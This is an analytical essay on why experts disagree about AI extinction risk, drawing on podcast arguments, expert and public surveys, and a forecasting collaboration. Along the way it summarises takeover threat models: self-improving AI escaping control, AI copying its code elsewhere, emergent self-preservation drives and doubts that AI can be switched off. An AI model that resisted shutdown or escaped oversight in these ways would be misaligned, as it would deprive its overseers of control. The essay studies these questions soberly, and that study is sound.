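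The thousands of pairs contain only 193 separate conclusions on existential risk, so a few unusual guests could affect the results. When the conclusions are repeatedly resampled to account for this, causal roots are 6 to 17 percentage points above their base rate and evaluative roots are 3 to 8 points below theirs (95% intervals). The distinction between causal premises and forecasts is less reliable, because "AI will escape" and "greater ability lets AI escape" are nearly the same claim.

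Values matter so little here partly because nearly everyone takes for granted that human extinction would be terrible. Values could matter more in deciding how much risk to accept in return for cures or wealth, but that is a different question from how large the risk is.

### Jobs and companionship

Only 37% of the pairs with opposite attitudes on jobs were in real conflict, and only 26% on companionship. In many pairs, both guests could be right. For example, AI could spare people tedious work, as optimists say, while most of the profits go to a few companies, as pessimists say.

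The guests who did disagree about jobs differed mainly in their forecasts. The economist Paul Krugman saw no sign of robots taking all our jobs, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee expected modest job losses for five years and rapid losses after that. Current employment statistics can test Krugman's claim, and later ones can test Lee's. The views of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio are harder to reconcile. Both expected automation to displace workers, but they disagreed about whether everyone would share the gains, whether the labour market would correct itself, and whether the change was desirable overall.

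Values were more prominent in the debate about companionship. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman objected to AI personas on dating platforms because he prefers real human interaction. He did not dispute any such measurement, and better data on users' moods would not resolve his objection.

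Evaluative premises made up 29.6% of the roots on companionship, nearly three times their share on existential risk. But this share was not reliably above their base rate (the interval runs from 9 points below it to 17 above), and causal disagreements were still more common. The result shows that the method can detect disagreements about values, so their scarcity in the debate on existential risk is unlikely to be just because the models missed them.

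### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun, who does not fear extinction from AI, and Yampolskiy, who thinks it is almost certain, both appeared on the podcast in 2024. The models found seven points where their arguments conflict, including three root disagreements.

| Root disagreement | LeCun | Yampolskiy | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will safeguards keep pace? | AI will improve gradually, so people can add safeguards at each stage | AI will keep improving and eventually modify itself, so permanent control is impossible | Forecast |
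| Can good AI systems stop rogue ones? | Yes, because many developers will have capable systems | Not after a failure that leaves no second chance | Causal |
| Does the history of countermeasures apply? | Yes, each advance has led to a countermeasure | No, because people could recover from those earlier failures | Factual |

The other four clashes depend on whether safeguards will keep pace with AI. One is over which machine AI resembles. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun says that engineers made jet engines safe through decades of adjustment, without first discovering a general principle of safety. He calls it "ridiculous" to think that getting AI slightly wrong would kill us. In the same podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says that someone whose account has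 been hacked can get a new password and credit card, but with an existential risk "you only get one chance".

LeCun made his claim about countermeasures while discussing persuasive AI. He expected people's own AI assistants to block manipulation much as spam filters block junk email, and described history as a "cat and mouse game". Fridman objected that with nuclear weapons it mattered who got them first. LeCun replied that AI would progress continuously and that breakthroughs would spread quickly, citing how others reproduced AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, within three months. His historical argument therefore depends on nobody getting far ahead.

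Yampolskiy accepts part of this history. He told Fridman that defenders "can definitely keep up for a while", but not indefinitely, because the gap in ability will become too big and an attacker needs to find only one weakness. The models classified this root disagreement as factual, but the two men disagree about whether past countermeasures are the right reference class for AI, and they could do so even if they agreed on every fact about those cases.

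A constant 1% chance each year of a failure that nobody survives accumulates, like the risks taken by Riley's 20 companies, and reaches 63% over a century. If people learn from smaller failures, so that the annual risk starts at 1% but falls by a tenth of its value each year, the chance over the century is only about 10%. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% would require a constant risk of nearly 9% a year. A failure is worse if it can't be undone, but that alone doesn't make catastrophe likely. The likelihood also depends on whether people get enough warning from failures they survive, and whether they can make systems safer faster than those systems become more dangerous.

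LeCun's comparison with jet engines assumes that developers can make AI systems safe. Yampolskiy answers that they have not made any system safe even at its present level of ability. Today's failures do limited damage because today's systems have limited abilities, and he expects the damage to grow as those abilities do.

LeCun's argument has 15 premises and Yampolskiy's has eight, although sceptics complain that the case for danger needs a long chain of reasoning. Across all the AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on only about 0.3 more premises than optimistic ones, after adjustment for topic and speaker. But the number of premises is a poor measure of how fragile an argument is. Several of LeCun's premises are separate reasons for reassurance, and some of them could fail without destroying his case.

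### Design or emergence, continuity or rupture

Koçak and colleagues describe the disagreements with two contrasts, one of which is between design and emergence. People on the design side expect a complex system to do what its makers built it to do, while those on the emergence side expect its parts and surroundings to produce behaviour nobody planned. LeCun thinks developers can make obedience to humans part of an AI's objective. Yampolskiy thinks a system that can rewrite itself, or store parts of its code elsewhere, will eventually escape any guarantee of obedience.

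The other contrast, between continuity and rupture, is about whether AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies or break it. The 2025 version of the study called this contrast evolution versus revolution and applied it to jobs. It used the first contrast, design versus emergence, to explain the debate on existential risk. LeCun and Yampolskiy differ on both contrasts even when they discuss only extinction.

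LeCun is also more optimistic than Yampolskiy about employment. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that economists had told him to expect a gradual shift between professions, not mass unemployment. Fortune (2026) reports that he still doesn't expect an AI jobs downturn any time soon. Yampolskiy told Fridman that people could lose all their jobs and that society would change completely within one generation.

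A general belief about historical change would explain why each man is consistent. So would a technical belief about whether AI will do everything better than people, because such an AI could both take their jobs and be hard to control. LeCun's other examples are better evidence of a general belief. He recalled that people once feared trains and electricity, and blamed jazz and comic books for social problems. He also argued that although the printing press led to 200 years of religious conflict in Europe, nobody today would call its overall effect negative. LeCun evidently applies his view of change to much more than AI, which makes it a background belief.

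### Can a causal premise be a background belief?

Koçak and colleagues say that accounts based on cultural priors and moral values would not predict the pattern they found. Their evidence against a direct clash of moral values is fairly strong, because if sceptics and people concerned about AI risk differed mainly in how much they cared about human survival or progress, their disagreement should often have traced back to premises about values.

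The evidence is much less informative about cultural priors or beliefs about history. LeCun's premise that safety improves along with a technology is causal, but he supports it with the example of jet engines, so it is also a background belief. The five types classify premises by content, not by where the speaker got them, and the 2025 version explicitly makes no claim about the origins of people's reasoning. Values could even be one of those origins. Someone who admires free markets might come to believe that competition makes products safe, and the models would include only the causal premise.

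Disagreements about what counts as evidence are also hard to find in the results. Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk lack testable hypotheses, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, described specific steps by which an AI could escape. The models labelled this root disagreement factual, although it is largely about what counts as a good argument. When the researchers corrected irregular labels by hand, they classed disputes over the validity of probability estimates as evaluative. They acknowledge that the five types do not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what justifies a belief. A general distrust of theory could therefore underlie root disagreements of several types.

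The 2025 version also suggests that the disputes over existential risk and jobs both reflect different views of how far limited knowledge and reasoning prevent people from making good decisions (bounded rationality). A general view of this kind would be a background belief about human nature, but the researchers inferred these views from arguments about AI and did not ask guests about other subjects.

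The revised study lists the arguments that guests made on each side. The table shows some of the most common arguments about existential risk and two less common ones about institutions. The last column separates background beliefs from technical ones.

| Argument | Side | Guests | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals displaces humanity | Pessimistic | 12 | AI |
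| AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology advance faster than human wisdom | Pessimistic | 10 | History and people |
| Self-improving AI escapes control | Pessimistic | 10 | AI |
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | Optimistic | 10 | AI |
| The danger is people misusing AI, not AI acting on its own | Optimistic | 8 | AI and people |
| People and institutions ignore dangers they have not experienced | Pessimistic | 6 | People and institutions |
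| Society already manages similar risks with laws and safeguards | Optimistic | 4 | Institutions |

Background beliefs appear on both sides, but the most common argument on each side is about AI itself. This somewhat favours the technical explanation, though guests in an interview about AI will tend to talk about AI. A guest who sees no path to superintelligence may have reached that view partly because earlier predictions of it failed. LeCun told Fridman that for 12 to 15 years he had heard people wrongly claim that human-level AI was imminent.

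The method may also miss some relevant background beliefs. The researchers told the models to keep a guest's philosophical and ethical ideas only if the guest used them to support a view about AI. Near the end of his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that many "doomers" hold their views because they don't think people are fundamentally good, or don't trust people or institutions to do the right thing. His claim is close to the background-beliefs hypothesis, but it doesn't appear in any of the 15 premises of the LeCun argument that the models compared with Yampolskiy's.

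But LeCun's diagnosis doesn't fit Yampolskiy very well. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he would like to assume normal people never want to kill on a huge scale, and worried about the small number who do. His argument that permanent control is impossible would apply even if everyone were good. LeCun also accepts that bad people exist, but he expects good people to have technology at least as powerful. On human malice, the two men disagree less about how common it is than about whether defence can keep up with attack.

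## Do wider outlooks predict views of AI in surveys?

Podcast interviews about AI seldom reveal what guests think about other subjects, because the hosts ask them about AI. Survey researchers can ask the same people about AI and about politics, science or government, then check whether the answers correlate. If background beliefs explain the disagreement over AI risk, answers about those other subjects should predict people's risk estimates well. So far, the main surveys of AI researchers have reported only answers about AI. Surveys that covered wider outlooks included questions about whether AI would be good or bad in general, but not about how likely a catastrophe was.

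### Tool or agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Field wrote mainly to people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated how well they knew eight technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements, which Field drew from objections researchers had raised in earlier interviews.

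Field found two clusters of answers. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who expected future AIs to have no goals of their own also tended to think that anyone could switch off a misbehaving AI and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. For each statement, the table gives the share of all experts who agreed and each group's average answer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

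| Statement | All experts who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
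| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

There were at most ten safety researchers, so their averages are rough. They differed little from the others on whether AI would try to preserve itself, but a great deal on whether people could switch it off, which is a technical question about control.

The 77% of experts who thought researchers should be concerned (78% in Field's abstract) agreed with a fairly weak claim. Since 43% of the experts thought catastrophic risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

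Field calls the two clusters worldviews, but the statements that define them are all about AI. Someone may regard AI as a tool because they see all technology that way, or because they have spent years working on language models and seen no sign that the models want anything. So the clusters are not a test of whether background beliefs matter. They also don't prove that experts form two camps, because the same statements would correlate if experts were spread evenly along a single scale from calm to worried.

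### Does unfamiliarity make researchers calm?

Only 21% of the experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, although much of the argument that AI would seek power rests on it. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.) Experts who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means the two answers share about 5% of their variation (0.23 squared).

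Some differences look larger. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of other experts. But only about 26 experts were familiar with the term, so the 15% is about four people.

Field suggests that sceptics' unfamiliarity with the research may explain their views more than disagreement with its premises does. If so, explaining the ideas should make them more worried. Field tested this by giving each expert one of four short passages at random. One was by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, another was a vivid scenario of the near future, and a third, used as a baseline, was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too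 small to distinguish from chance.

Field also takes this resistance as a sign of robust worldviews, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that sceptics mainly lack information. The experiment was too weak to support either conclusion. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and each read for less than five minutes. At the Harvard event, an hour of argument raised newcomers' estimates by 12 percentage points on average. But the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could repeat the other side's case, and hardly changed their estimates. Unfamiliarity may well keep some machine learning researchers calm, but it can't explain why the best-informed sceptics remain unconvinced.

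People can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the experts expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although 63% had never heard of the argument for them or knew only its name.

Worry about AI could also lead people to read about its dangers, and some worried people go on to work in AI safety. The few safety researchers in Field's survey could produce most of the correlation by themselves. Suppose they made up 9% of respondents and scored two points above everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale. They rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated so firmly that the correlation would then be nearly −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other experts.

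A wider outlook could lead people both to read about AI risk and to worry about it. Field cites a distinction by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People who take an engineering approach start from problems in existing systems, while those who take a philosophical approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments. Someone with philosophical tastes might enjoy papers about instrumental convergence and find them convincing. Gus, the sceptic who came to distrust thought experiments at college, might neither enjoy them nor be convinced. Trust in thought experiments would be a background belief about evidence, but Field did not ask the experts how they reason about other subjects.

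Researchers could separate these explanations by first asking people how far they trust long theoretical arguments on several subjects. They could then assign a random half of them to a thorough course on AI safety and compare the two groups some months later. If people are calm because they are unfamiliar with AI safety, the course should worry them regardless of how far they trust such arguments. If outlook matters more, it should mainly worry those who already trusted them.

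### Thousands of researchers, asked about AI

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, in which a team at University College London collected 4,260 responses from people who had written AI papers. The responses were collected in the summer of 2024. When asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only about 3% of those who answered named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse at 10% and misinformation at 9%.

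The 3% figure depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling future AI or aligning it with human values. The categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and human disempowerment add up to 10.4%, almost as much as malicious use. That is an upper limit on the share of people, because one answer could count in up to three categories.

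Naming a worry also differs from estimating a probability. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and expects a lot of AI-generated fraud next year could reasonably name fraud as their worry.

The best-known earlier survey, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Field, roughly 40% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, conceals their uncertainty, and leaves no room for those who would describe the dangers differently. They also note that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk.

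A wide spread of percentages does reveal disagreement, although the objection about uncertainty is fair and the format of a question can change the answer enormously. The 3% and the 40% are compatible because an open question about worries can't distinguish a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 0.01% from one who puts it at 10% if both are more worried about misinformation.

O'Donovan and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Narayanan and Kapoor make claims about how slowly technologies spread and how people keep control of them. A researcher who rejects those claims and expects superintelligence within five years might still worry most about which government or company will misuse it.

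One technical belief, that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, did go with greater worry about existential risk or alignment. About half of the researchers held this belief, but only 5% of them named either as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were much more likely to complain of hype (10% against 2%). O’Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers by gender, employer, optimism about AI and opinion of the public's understanding, but they report no questions about subjects other than AI.

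*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of the group. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They thought 18 had a better than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if the world carried on as usual. With practical safeguards in place, the number fell to five.

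These catastrophes are far smaller than extinction, but the fall from 18 to five suggests that experts' estimates depend heavily on how people respond. The study reports ratings of AI's harms, of who is vulnerable to them and of who should act, but no measure of how much experts generally trust governments and companies. We therefore can't tell whether more trusting experts were more confident that the safeguards would be put in place.

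### Politics and faith in science among AI scientists

For the doctoral dissertation *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) surveyed about 2,200 scientists in the United States who had published on AI. They rated themselves from liberal to conservative on social and economic issues. They also said whether scientists know best what is good for the public, and whether science is the best way to understand the world and produce reliable knowledge.

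Bao first allowed for age, gender and the slight overlap between seeing risks and seeing benefits. The scientists' politics and beliefs about science accounted for another 4.6% of the variation in how much risk they saw in AI, and another 8.6% in how much benefit they saw. More conservative scientists saw less risk and more benefit, as did those who deferred more to scientists' judgment. Faith in science as a source of knowledge was the best predictor of seeing benefits, but it had no clear relationship with seeing risks.

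Background beliefs predict a little about AI experts' views. The survey items on risk covered greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty, and job losses, but not extinction. American liberals and conservatives already disagree about several of these risks, so politics should predict worries about them better than it predicts fear of a rogue AI. Attention to political news predicted perceived risk better than any of the beliefs did, and scientists could have picked up worries about AI from that news whatever their general outlook.

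The scientists in Bao's sample who saw large benefits from AI were barely more likely than the others to see small risks. The largest group, 41% of the sample, saw both large risks and large benefits. These results also count against one simple account of the disagreement, in which optimists about technology see large benefits and small risks while pessimists see the reverse.

### What cultural values add

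Studies of the general public have measured outlooks more thoroughly. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021. It measured four values: individualism (wanting people to look after themselves without interference), egalitarianism (wanting more equality between groups), general risk aversion (dislike of risks in everyday life) and techno-scepticism (unease about new technology and its developers' motives).

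The table compares how much of the variation in people's opinions the researchers could explain with and without the direct effects of these values. Both versions of their model include characteristics such as age, education, income and politics.

| Opinion about AI | Explained without the four values | Explained with them |
|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| It will benefit society | 11.0% | 26.2% |
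| It needs careful management | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| The government should regulate it | 8.4% | 20.1% |

Adding the values roughly doubled, or more than doubled, what the model could explain. This is the strongest evidence in any of these surveys that a wider outlook shapes opinions about AI. But part of it comes from techno-scepticism, which the researchers measured with statements such as "I am worried about where all this technology is leading". People who agreed might well have been thinking of AI, so we learn less about the origins of their opinion from this link than we would from a link with, say, trust in courts.

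The direction of the effects also fits poorly with the background-beliefs hypothesis. Egalitarians and risk-averse people usually have more doubts about new technologies, but in this survey they supported AI more than others did. If people applied a general outlook to each new technology, these two groups should have been more doubtful about AI too. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated systems would weaken unfair hierarchies. If so, the effect of a value depends on what people believe AI will do.

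Their model assumes that values influence opinions about AI and not the other way round. They argued that AI was not prominent enough in public debate to change anyone's basic values. That was reasonable in 2021, but since ChatGPT's release, some people may have become uneasy about technology in general because of AI.

*Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?* (Većkalov, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2023) compared several outlooks as predictors of scepticism in two Dutch samples totalling 614 people. A sceptic here is someone who distrusts AI, which is almost the opposite of a sceptic about AI risk. Spirituality was a key predictor of distrust in AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing, while religiosity consistently predicted distrust only in gene editing. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes spiritual people as relying more on personal experience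 than on scientific methods. It quotes Bastiaan Rutjens, a co-author, as saying that politics and religion are usually not the main reasons for scepticism about AI.

Spirituality predicts opinions of three unrelated technologies, as the background-beliefs hypothesis would lead us to expect. However, the best predictor among several can still be weak. Spirituality may also matter less outside highly secular countries, where the distinction between spirituality and religion may be particularly relevant (University of Amsterdam, 2023). It also seems unlikely to explain why LeCun and Hinton disagree about AI risk.

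### Eleven outlooks in 24 countries

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) reports the broadest test. It uses provisional data from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as family, religion and politics. Among 40,960 respondents in 24 country samples, 33,803 said whether AI was good or bad for humanity, and 57% of them said it was good. Most of the respondents who didn't say either had not heard of AI.

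The strongest predictor of a favourable answer was the belief that science and technology make the world better. It was among the ten most useful predictors at least some of the time in every country. In nine of the eleven groups described below, people were about 5 to 17 percentage points more likely to call AI good if they were one standard deviation more optimistic about science than others in their country.

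But this belief did not sharply separate people who called AI good from those who called it bad. Given one person from each group, the full statistical model correctly identified which was which 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the question about science, it was still correct 75% of the time, because other answers contained much of the same information.

Flanders and Nungsari then sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their answers about AI. The share calling AI good ranged only from 49.1% among "religious social traditionalists" to 62.2% among "secular private-choice individualists". If people's opinions of AI followed from a general worldview, some groups should have been strongly in favour and others strongly against. Three religious groups were above 60%, and the most secular and liberal group was at 54%.

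Differences between the groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in individual answers. Someone who guessed that every person answered "good" would be right 57% of the time. Knowing each person's group would change that guess only for the religious social traditionalists, and would raise accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

The groups depend on the method, and the researchers describe their work as exploratory. When they rebuilt the groups with equal numbers of people from each country, many respondents changed groups. The range widened to 50.5%–67.6%, but the groups still explained at most about 1% of the variation.

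These results would make sense if people's views of AI depend more on a narrow belief about what science does for the world than on a whole worldview. Many religious people are optimistic about technology, and many secular people are not. This explanation would be compatible with the background-beliefs hypothesis, since a belief about the record of science and technology is a belief about history. LeCun expresses such a belief when he cites trains, electricity and the printing press. But the interviews took place in 2024 and 2025, when AI was already in the news, so some people may have had AI in mind when they answered questions about science.

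Optimism about science does not predict views of AI everywhere. Of three groups of countries, the group made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco was on average the least optimistic about science, but it had the highest share of people calling AI good (66% of those who gave an opinion). Optimism about science didn't reliably predict opinions of AI within those countries either. However, many people in Indonesia and Egypt had not heard of AI, so those who gave an opinion were not typical.

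### Good or bad is not an estimate of extinction

A survey that asks only whether AI is good or bad can make someone who thinks AI could end humanity look more optimistic than someone who thinks it can't. A person who sees a 5% chance of extinction might still call AI good for humanity because they expect cures and wealth in most of the remaining futures. Another who thinks extinction is impossible might call AI bad because it will take people's jobs.

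Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel viewed AI's effects more favorably than the public did, but thought AI was twice as likely to cause a disaster killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage.

Like the fixed answer bands in the Harvard survey, a question with only two possible answers can also hide large disagreements about the risk.

### How strong would the link have to be?

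We can ask how far apart people's estimates of extinction would be if a wider outlook predicted them as well as it predicts these other opinions. Suppose estimates vary so much that one standard deviation is a factor of ten. Compare two people at opposite ends of the outlook, one of them two standard deviations above the average and the other two below. If the correlation between outlook and the logarithm of the estimate is r, their estimates should typically differ by

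ratio = 10^(4r)

| Share of variation explained | Where a share of this size appeared | Correlation | Ratio between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Eleven value groups, AI good or bad | 0.08 | 2 |
| 4.6% | AI scientists' politics and beliefs about science, social risks | 0.21 | 7 |
| 15.2% | Four cultural values, benefit to society | 0.39 | 36 |
| 25% | None of these studies | 0.50 | 100 |

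An outlook would have to explain about a quarter of the variation in estimates to produce a hundredfold difference even between people at opposite extremes. The four cultural values come closest, at 15.2%, but that figure includes the techno-scepticism questions, which may partly measure opinions of AI.

The calculation is rough and probably understates the role of outlook. Careless survey answers weaken correlations. If half of the variation in a measure of outlook were noise, the true share explained would be twice the measured one. Estimates of extinction may also vary more than I assumed for this example, and a wider spread would raise every ratio. Most importantly, these researchers did not ask about the beliefs that sceptics and the concerned bring up, such as whether institutions act in time or whether large changes usually come slowly. Those beliefs might predict estimates of extinction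 much better than individualism or spirituality does.

### Would the same pattern hold among experts?

Optimism about science is the best predictor of public opinion on AI, but it may be of little use for predicting experts' estimates of the risk. Nearly all AI researchers are optimistic about science, and a belief that almost everyone in a group shares can't explain why its members disagree. O'Donovan and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of AI researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% in a survey of the British public.

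Technical knowledge can also make people's opinions depend more on how AI is used. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues gave their survey to 425 students who had just finished a graduate course on AI, most of whom worked in technical jobs. The public's support for AI varied little between uses, but the students strongly supported it in medical diagnosis and self-driving cars and were wary of it in weapons and predictive policing. The four values generally influenced the students' support in the same direction as the public's. Still, people who judge each use separately can depart more easily from their general outlook.

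But a general outlook could also matter more among people who have argued about AI risk for years than in any of these national samples, because they have had far more reason to make their beliefs fit together. Flanders and Nungsari cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that ordinary citizens' opinions are less consistent with one another than those of political elites. Most people have had little reason to connect their view of AI with their views of government or history, and politicians have only recently begun to show them how. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which draws on a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025, found that opinions of AI scientists were less politicised than opinions of climate scientists.

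## Could recruitment, trust and personality explain the gap instead?

Surveys have not yet linked beliefs about history or institutions to estimates of extinction risk, so the evidence that these beliefs divide well-informed people comes largely from the 22 participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. But the two groups also did different jobs, knew different people and trusted different authorities, and they may have had different temperaments. Any of these differences could have kept them disagreeing through eight weeks of argument, whatever they believed about history or human nature.

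### How the organisers chose the camps

Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues found the concerned participants partly through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. They also looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists at research organisations such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch.

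As a result, you could usually guess a participant's occupation and social circle from their camp. The main exceptions were the two sceptical domain experts and several concerned participants who had good public records on short-run forecasts. To separate the effect of a belief from the effect of a community, researchers need more people who break this pattern, such as worried superforecasters and sceptical safety researchers. Some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were worried enough to give higher estimates than the typical expert, but the organisers looked elsewhere for their concerned participants.

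Suppose, for example, that 80% of forecasters and 30% of safety researchers believe the world changes slowly, but that within each profession this belief is unrelated to how dangerous people think AI is, perhaps because they pick up their risk estimates from colleagues. If organisers recruit sceptics from the forecasters and concerned participants from the safety researchers, 80% of the sceptics will believe in slow change, compared with 30% of the concerned participants. Beliefs about history will then seem to explain the disagreement, even though they explain none of it.

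Researchers would need many more than 22 people to statistically separate two causes that nearly always occur together. With 22, even a simple correlation must be about 0.57 or stronger for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The overlap was looser in the 2022 tournament, where 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Field also found a division by occupation when asking whether artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. Safety researchers averaged 1.86 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.18 for academics and 2.93 for people in industry. Field did not choose people for their views, so the division doesn't come only from how one team recruited. But we don't know how many safety researchers became worried through their work and how many took up the work because they were worried.

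A community can also teach its members what to count as good evidence. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary said they put less faith in argument after learning from academic philosophy that convincing arguments often fail to convince other philosophers. Members of LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, also take arguments seriously but have reached agreement on some large questions. The reader suggested that this agreement might make them more optimistic about argument, or that they might agree simply because they have similar personalities. If the first suggestion is right, the community influences its members' estimates by giving them a background belief, so the community explanation and the background-belief explanation are both correct.

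Recruitment may also help explain why so few people changed their minds. The organisers looked for people who could present their side well, and those people had probably heard the usual objections already. Neither camp included anyone still undecided, who might have been easier to persuade. However, recruitment did not create the opinions, because the sceptics had given their low estimates in 2022, before anyone assigned them to a camp.

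### Whose change of mind would matter?

Among the questions with answers due by 2030, the most informative one for each camp was about its own peers. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, up from about 0.4%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would say that their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe had halved. The five were Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah.

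The last column of the table compares the value of each answer with the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. All figures are medians.

| Event by 2030 | Camp | Chance of event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if not | Share of maximum information value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Sceptics | 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 0.43% |
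| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |

Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said they would not change their estimates at all. Gus said these researchers seemed to think very differently and that "it would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind".

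The two questions involve changes of different sizes, which may exaggerate the sceptics' indifference. The superforecasters' median would have to rise more than twelvefold to reach 5%, whereas the researchers only had to halve their estimates. If a researcher goes from 40% to 20%, their estimate is still 200 times that of a sceptic at 0.1%. A fairer comparison would have both groups of experts change their estimates by the same factor.

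Trust also affected questions that seem to be about technology. The sceptics' second most informative question was whether a panel of top superforecasters would be at least 90% sure that a technology capable of causing human extinction would exist by 2100. The concerned were asked whether experts they chose themselves would judge that alignment had been solved in theory. Both camps gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would stay at 0.1%.

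### Riley and Claire

The question about alignment researchers would be expected to push the camps further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues give the forecasts of the median pair: Riley, who is concerned, and Claire, the sceptic who put the risk at one in a billion. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates, and Claire thought 1%. The compromise between the two forecasts is 4.8%.

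| Situation | Riley's estimate | Claire's estimate | Gap in percentage points | Distance on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 30% | 0.0000001% | 30.0 | 5.96 |
| The researchers halve their estimates | 15% | 0.0000001% | 15.0 | 2.85 |
| They do not | 33.8% | 0.0000001% | 33.8 | 6.77 |
| Average, at the compromise probability | 32.9% | 0.0000001% | 32.9 | 6.58 |

Riley's estimate has to rise if the researchers don't change their minds, because Riley's original 30% already includes a one-in-five chance of good news. Claire's estimate stays the same either way. Since the compromise probability makes good news unlikely, the expected distance grows by 10.33%. (Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 33.1 points, apparently through the same slip as with Blake and Yael.)

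The expected gap would stay at 30 points under Riley's forecast and grow to 33.6 under Claire's. It would grow under Claire's only because she is almost certain that the researchers won't reconsider.

### Following peers or learning from them

People might change their minds when a peer does for two reasons. They might defer to the group, adopting its opinion because it is the group's. Or they might treat the change as evidence, since a careful colleague who suddenly becomes much less worried has probably learned something that might persuade them too. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second reason is more likely but leave it to future research to separate the two.

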